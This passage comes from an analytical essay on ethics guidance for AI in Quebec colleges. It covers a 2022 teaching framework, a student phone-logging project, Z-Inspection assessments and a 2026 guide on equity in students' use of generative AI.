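Collin's slides list the framework beside texts from UNESCO and the European Commission. *Pour une utilisation éthique de l'intelligence artificielle en éducation*, a May 2023 article in the teachers' magazine *Spectre*, also described it. The article credited the framework to scientists at the Université de Montréal, although none of the framework's authors worked there, and presented it as intended for companies that develop AI as well as for teachers.

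This is evidence that people know of the framework, but not that a college has built a course on it. Colleges also have alternatives, such as *InitIAtion* (2025), a modular kit for teaching Quebec college students about generative AI. According to its abstract, the kit is based on UNESCO's framework and advice from Quebec's Conseil supérieur de l'éducation. The 2022 framework also needs one update, because its aims are tied to the province's 2019 digital competency framework and the Ministère de l'Éducation du Québec has since published a new edition, *Cadre de référence de la compétence numérique* (2026).

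### The digital citizenship project

The digital citizenship project let the researchers try related ideas with students. In an abstract for a 2022 conference at HEC Montréal, a business school, they proposed using both the project and the framework to define the core of digital citizenship training in colleges.

Bruneault and colleagues collected the project's phone data in the winter term of 2021. Fifty volunteers from four colleges, 34 women and 16 men, installed a program that recorded how they used their Android phones for 30 to 60 days. The program logged about 15 million interactions, such as taps and scrolls. The lightest users made about 1,000 a day and the heaviest nearly 25,000.

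The researchers recruited fewer than the 60 volunteers they had hoped for, and they did so during the pandemic, when all the colleges were teaching remotely and students had more reason to be on their phones. They therefore treated the results as a set of portraits and did not generalise to all college students. They were less careful about sex differences. The main text reports no significant difference between men and women, but the appendix attributes over 33% of the women's recorded use to TikTok and little more than 3% of the men's. A few heavy users could account for much of that gap in such a small group, but the researchers should have explained it.

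The team used the findings to design activities and ran them at the four colleges between October 2022 and March 2023. The largest event was a Digital Citizenship Week at Cégep André-Laurendeau in November 2022. At the TikTok stand, students watched a few minutes of a stranger's feed and used cards to guess the person's age, gender, education and other characteristics. Their guesses were often close. The organisers could then discuss how much a feed reveals about its user, and how far the students, like the algorithm, had relied on stereotypes.

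The classroom workshops came closest to the framework. Students discussed invented cases of AI use in particular social settings and tried to anticipate the consequences. Some already knew a good deal about the issues and others were new to them, but all agreed that they had never discussed them in a college course. This supports the authors' view that there was a gap to fill, at least among the students they met.

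The project provides much weaker evidence on whether the activities worked. The researchers had planned to give participants questionnaires but found this impractical at the events, so they relied on comments from participants and from the experts who ran the activities. Bruneault and colleagues reported gains in skill and confidence based on these comments, which can show that students enjoyed an event or found it interesting, but not what they learned. For example, several students at the password stand said they planned to change their passwords, but the researchers did not report whether any did.

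The team recommended funding such activities properly and training teachers. It also proposed a dedicated course in the general education that all college students take, which would be a large commitment based on favourable comments. The project has had some influence on teaching materials, since CTREQ's *L'utilisation du numérique et le développement de la pensée critique* (2024), a resource on digital technology and critical thinking, lists the report among its references.

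### Can anyone teach ethical competency?

The framework's bibliography includes a 2017 article by Jay on Dewey and the notion of competency, whose title asks whether ethical competency might be impossible to teach. The authors' own definition gives some reason to think it might be. They held that competency begins with noticing an ethical problem, but a teacher who hands out a case in an ethics class has already told students there is one. They also held that competent action is voluntary, whereas students in a compulsory course may say whatever earns a good grade.

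A pragmatist can reply that this objection treats teaching as handing over knowledge. For Dewey, people learn by working through problems, so a teacher's job is to set up situations in which students run into difficulties and investigate them together. Lacroix and colleagues similarly held that people who become aware of their own habits can begin to change them. At the TikTok stand, for example, students first guessed facts about a stranger and only afterwards had to consider the prejudices behind their guesses.

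This is a convincing account of how ethical competency could develop, but teachers would still need a way to tell whether it had. Supiot (2024), in *L'éthique est-elle une compétence*, asked how to assess it in schools and universities, and quoted a definition of competency as the ability to handle professional problems satisfactorily. In ethics, people often disagree about what is satisfactory. Whether students notice an ethical problem may be easier to assess than how well they judge it. Some weeks after a course, a teacher in another subject could give students an ordinary work assignment that contains an ethical problem, without mentioning ethics. The teacher could then count how many of them raise the problem, compared with students who had not taken the course.

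## LEN.IA and guidance on generative AI in colleges, 2023 to 2026

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write students' essays. From 2023, Sabourin Laflamme's work for colleges and universities was largely about generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, sound, video or code on request) and the students who stood to lose from it. She also trained and advised organisations through LEN.IA.

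### LEN.IA's work with organisations

In June 2024 she described three kinds of applied work at LEN.IA, according to *Action IA*. Its members train people in AI ethics, using the 2022 framework and the teaching kit. They help organisations develop frameworks for using AI responsibly. They also take part in assessments of AI systems and coordinate some of them, building on their collaboration with the international research group Z-Inspection.

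She did not name any clients, systems or results. Consultants often have to keep client work confidential, but without a published case, outsiders cannot check whether LEN.IA's advice has changed anything.

Roberto Zicari, a computer scientist, and his colleagues designed the Z-Inspection process to apply the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI to real systems. In the set-up phase, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, recruit experts from several disciplines and agree with the system's owner on what they will examine. In the assessment phase, the team works through scenarios of how people use the system and compares the developers' claims with the evidence. Members first describe problems in their own words and then match them to the guidelines' principles and requirements, so a doctor can raise a concern that no checklist includes. In the last phase, the team discusses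 conflicts between values and makes recommendations.

Zicari and colleagues (2021) published one such case in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. The system monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when a call suggested cardiac arrest. On past calls, it had recognised about 84% of cardiac arrests, compared with about 73% for dispatchers, but it had raised slightly more false alarms. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers who did not. The assessors asked whether dispatchers distrusted alerts that came with no explanation, which a test of accuracy alone would not show, and whether the system worked as well for callers who spoke Danish with an accent.

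Bruneault was one of the paper's roughly forty authors, but Sabourin Laflamme was not, so it illustrates LEN.IA's method rather than her own casework. The paper also bears on whose judgement should prevail when experts and affected people disagree, a question she and Bruneault left open in 2022. A Z-Inspection team can set out such a disagreement clearly, but the owner still decides how to respond.

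### Can AI and equity go together?

Sabourin Laflamme had already addressed generative AI in a talk on equity, diversity and inclusion in higher education. In its title, she asked whether they and AI made a happy marriage. She almost certainly gave the talk in the second half of April 2023. In *Rapport annuel*, Chaoui and Landry (2023) listed a webinar with the same long title that month at the Observatoire sur la réussite en enseignement supérieur, which promotes student success in Quebec's colleges and universities. A dated image in her slides points to the second half of the month. In March, the observatory had published a dossier by Descheneau-Guay (2023), *Équité, diversité et inclusion (EDI)*, with a section on AI and algorithmic discrimination.

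Sabourin Laflamme began by saying that AI could widen access to education for the most vulnerable groups, and that data on how students learn could help teachers spot difficulties as they arise. But she also argued that technologies carry the values and prejudices of the people who make them. To illustrate bias, she showed what the image generator DALL-E had produced from the prompt "Successful CEO".

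Her legal training is clearest in her account of discrimination. Quebec law prohibits discrimination on 14 grounds, including age, sex and ethnic origin. Discrimination is indirect when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. AI can discriminate through a proxy, a permitted piece of information that correlates with a prohibited one. A college might use software to predict which students will drop out. Deleting ethnic origin from the data may not prevent discrimination if the software can use postal codes, which often correlate with ethnic origin.

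She was less careful about ChatGPT, which she called a compulsive liar, citing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who want to hide the truth, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Her own explanation, that such systems are meant to produce plausible text, fits bullshitting better. By 2026 she and her co-authors were advising teachers against this kind of language, because talking about AI as if it were a person encourages people to trust it too much.

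### Ethics review of college research

In 2025 LEN.IA released a guide to the ethics review of college research that uses AI or personal digital data, as a preprint on the Open Science Framework. A research ethics board normally has to approve a project before researchers can study human participants. In *Les comités d'éthique de la recherche en milieu collégial* (2024), Masella, Dupras and Marceau studied these boards in the colleges, including concerns about the boards' resources and the review of projects that fall under more than one authority.

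The digital citizenship project, whose researchers logged students' phone use, shows why such reviews can be hard. A board reviewing a similar study would need to know exactly what the logging software records, whether someone could identify a student from the pattern of use, and whether the software captures anything about friends who never agreed to take part. Boards used to questionnaires and interviews may not think to ask about these things.

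### The January 2026 guide

The guide by Boivin and colleagues is about equity and inclusion in students' use of generative AI. They wrote it for college and university managers, programme directors and teachers, and licensed it so that institutions can adapt it for non-commercial use. They limited it to effects on students, and to the use of generative AI in learning, teaching and assessment. It does not cover research, administration, teachers' working conditions or the environment.

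They also chose to cover risks and not benefits, because they thought the existing literature leaned towards the benefits. That is a reasonable aim for a short guide, but it means a college cannot use the guide alone to decide whether to adopt a tool. The examples are invented, so they show how an inequality could arise but not how often it does.

The authors first defined equity as a feeling or perception of justice, and then as adapting support to people's different situations. They need the second definition because students who never learn that another university offers a better AI model may not feel any injustice, but are still worse off.

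### Access and disability

In one of the guide's examples, students at two universities take courses that encourage AI use. The richer university provides a paid model that can analyse large numbers of scientific articles. Students at the poorer one have only free models, with tighter limits and more errors. Two similar groups could get different results because of their institutions' budgets. Boivin and colleagues recommended that institutions give all their students tools of comparable quality, and that colleges and universities share solutions across the network so that a gap between students does not become a gap between institutions.

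They thought students needed a good computer, a stable connection and some understanding of when an answer may be misleading, in addition to equal access to software. Teachers need training too, because a teacher who has to learn alone, in their own time, may give unclear instructions to a whole class.

The guide's discussion of disability is among its most useful parts. It describes a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who is encouraged to use an AI assistant to plan his work. The assistant becomes one more thing for him to manage, because its frequent reminders and suggestions distract him and the course deadlines assume that he mastered it in the first weeks. The guide also warns that institutions might use AI to justify cutting human help, and that captioning or dictation software might work badly for the people who depend on it.

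They connected this to technoableism, a term from the philosopher of technology Ashley Shew. It describes promises that technology will empower disabled people, when those promises also reinforce the idea that disability is a defect to repair. A college with this attitude might give a student an app when a longer deadline would help more. They recommended rigorous tests of whether each tool is accessible and useful to disabled students. This is good advice, though small colleges would struggle to run such tests alone.

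### Information and its errors

Generative AI can invent facts and references, and some students are better at noticing than others. In the authors' example, two students ask an AI model for scientific articles. One knows she must check the references, while the other trusts the model and receives two that do not exist. The authors feared that the second student's mark would depend less on his effort or knowledge of the subject than on his ability to detect AI errors.

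This would not necessarily be unfair, because checking that a source exists is part of academic work and a teacher may reasonably grade it. It would be unfair if nobody had taught the second student to check, which is why the authors wanted teachers to explain the risk openly.

They were also concerned about what AI models leave out. A student who asks how economists analyse growth and the environment might get a fluent summary of carbon pricing and market regulation that omits degrowth and feminist and decolonial approaches. Much of the models' training data is Western and in English, and the models tend to produce what is statistically likely. Students were advised to use several sources and ask which perspectives are missing. However, a textbook or lecturer can leave out the same approaches, and a student can ask the model for alternatives. Without a comparison between AI and the sources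 students would otherwise use, the example cannot show that AI narrows what they read.

### Suspicion of cheating

The third theme is assessment. When the rules on AI are unclear, students who already know how colleges work are better at guessing what teachers will accept. Teachers can also be more suspicious of some students than others. In one example, a teacher accuses a student of using AI because her writing has become more fluent. She wrote the essay herself, but has to go through a long appeal to prove it. A classmate who did use AI escapes notice because his text is conventional.

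Detection software may not make this fairer. Boivin and colleagues wrote that detectors are liable to misclassify work by students writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers, but very few by American schoolchildren. But Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, built detectors for a standardised test and found no bias against non-native speakers. Both teams studied English, so their results may not apply to a French-language college.

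The guide recommends stating clearly which uses of AI are allowed for each task, talking with students before deciding that they cheated, and providing an impartial appeal. It also recommends that teachers tell students about their own use of AI to set or grade work. According to the guide, changing the form of an assessment can replace one kind of unfairness with another. An oral presentation makes some cheating harder, but it disadvantages students with anxiety, and confident speakers can still use AI to prepare.

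### Teaching and the right to refuse

The authors' fourth theme was what students stop learning when AI does part of the work. In a course based on case studies, students who already think critically might question the AI's suggestions and improve their analysis. Less experienced students might copy the suggestions and get little practice at analysis. The authors recommended that teachers use AI only where it serves a learning objective and state which tasks students must do without it.

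They also wanted students to be free to refuse AI tools, especially if using one means creating an account or submitting their work. In their example, a teacher asks a class to upload essays to a platform that gives feedback but keeps the texts to train its models. Some students refuse for good reasons, such as an insecure immigration status, and then miss the feedback. A real right to refuse therefore requires an equally good alternative, which would often be comments from the teacher. They recommended preserving human feedback and class discussion, partly because newly arrived students may depend on them to meet people. But both take teachers' time, and the guide excludes teachers' working conditions.

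### Does generative AI widen the gap between students?

The authors' evidence on lost skills is mixed. One study they cited relied on self-reports about thinking from knowledge workers rather than students. They also cited Deng and colleagues' review of experiments, *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, which found that ChatGPT reduced mental effort but generally improved academic performance. That result is compatible with the authors' worry about lost skills but does not confirm it.

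Some research suggests a narrower gap. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave professionals short writing tasks. ChatGPT made them faster, improved their work, and helped the weaker writers most. But the researchers measured how well people wrote with ChatGPT, not what they could do afterwards. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than other students on practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

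AI can therefore narrow the gap in students' coursework while the gap in their underlying abilities stays the same or widens. This supports the authors' advice to decide which tasks students must do alone. It also suggests that a college should test students without AI before concluding that a tool has helped them.

The guide needs more balance on disability. In *The use of generative AI by students with disabilities in higher education*, Zhao, Cox and Chen (2025) surveyed disabled students, who used chatbots and rewriting tools to deal with difficulties in academic writing. The students also worried about wrong answers, breaches of academic integrity and the cost of subscriptions, much as Boivin and colleagues would expect. A survey like this can show that students find the tools useful, but not that their results improve. The survey is still a reason not to ban AI from a course without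 asking the students who rely on it.

### The guide beside Quebec's official guidance

In 2023 Sabourin Laflamme told her audience that no legal or ethical framework existed for using AI in higher education. By 2026 colleges had many documents to choose from. The Gouvernement du Québec adopted principles for higher education that include wider access to AI, critical AI literacy, academic integrity, and exploring how AI could improve teaching and student success. The guide deliberately left that last topic to others.

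Boivin and colleagues cited Boulianne's *Intégration responsable de l'intelligence artificielle dans les établissements d'enseignement supérieur* (2025), a practical guide for institutions. Antoine Congost, who had described the limited effect of the Montreal Declaration, was one of the guide's coordinators. The 2026 portrait by Poellhuber, Chaker and colleagues, *Cas d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle en enseignement supérieur*, covers how colleges and universities use AI. A manager could use it to find possible applications, then use the January guide to consider which students each application might disadvantage.

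The education ministry also published ethics recommendations by Vallerand (2026), of Obvia, which coordinated the drafting. The advisers included Simon Collin, whose slides had listed the 2022 framework. In a separate questionnaire for assessing an AI system, the Ministère de l'Éducation asks whether anyone has carefully considered ways of reaching the same goal without AI. Boivin and colleagues similarly warned against treating technology as the complete answer to a complex problem.

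Individual colleges have written their own rules. Cégep Édouard-Montpetit requires fair access to tools and training wherever it allows generative AI, and forbids entering personal data. That is stricter than the January guide, which calls for strong data protection and informed consent. In its January 2026 charter, the Cégep régional de Lanaudière (2026) describes intellectual integrity as respecting other people's ideas and citing one's sources. This definition works well for copying from a person, but less well for AI text with no human author to credit. Boivin and colleagues wanted institutions to update their policies for such cases.

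Colleges can also teach students directly. Joussemet (2025) developed the InitIAtion kit at the Cégep de Saint-Laurent, after consultations and trials there, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI.

Sabourin Laflamme co-wrote *La parole aux milieux collégial et universitaire* (2025) with 12 others. The Obvia report, led by Lyse Langlois, presents surveys on generative AI in colleges and universities. She and Bruneault also reviewed articles for an issue of *Médiations et médiatisations*, a Université TÉLUQ journal.
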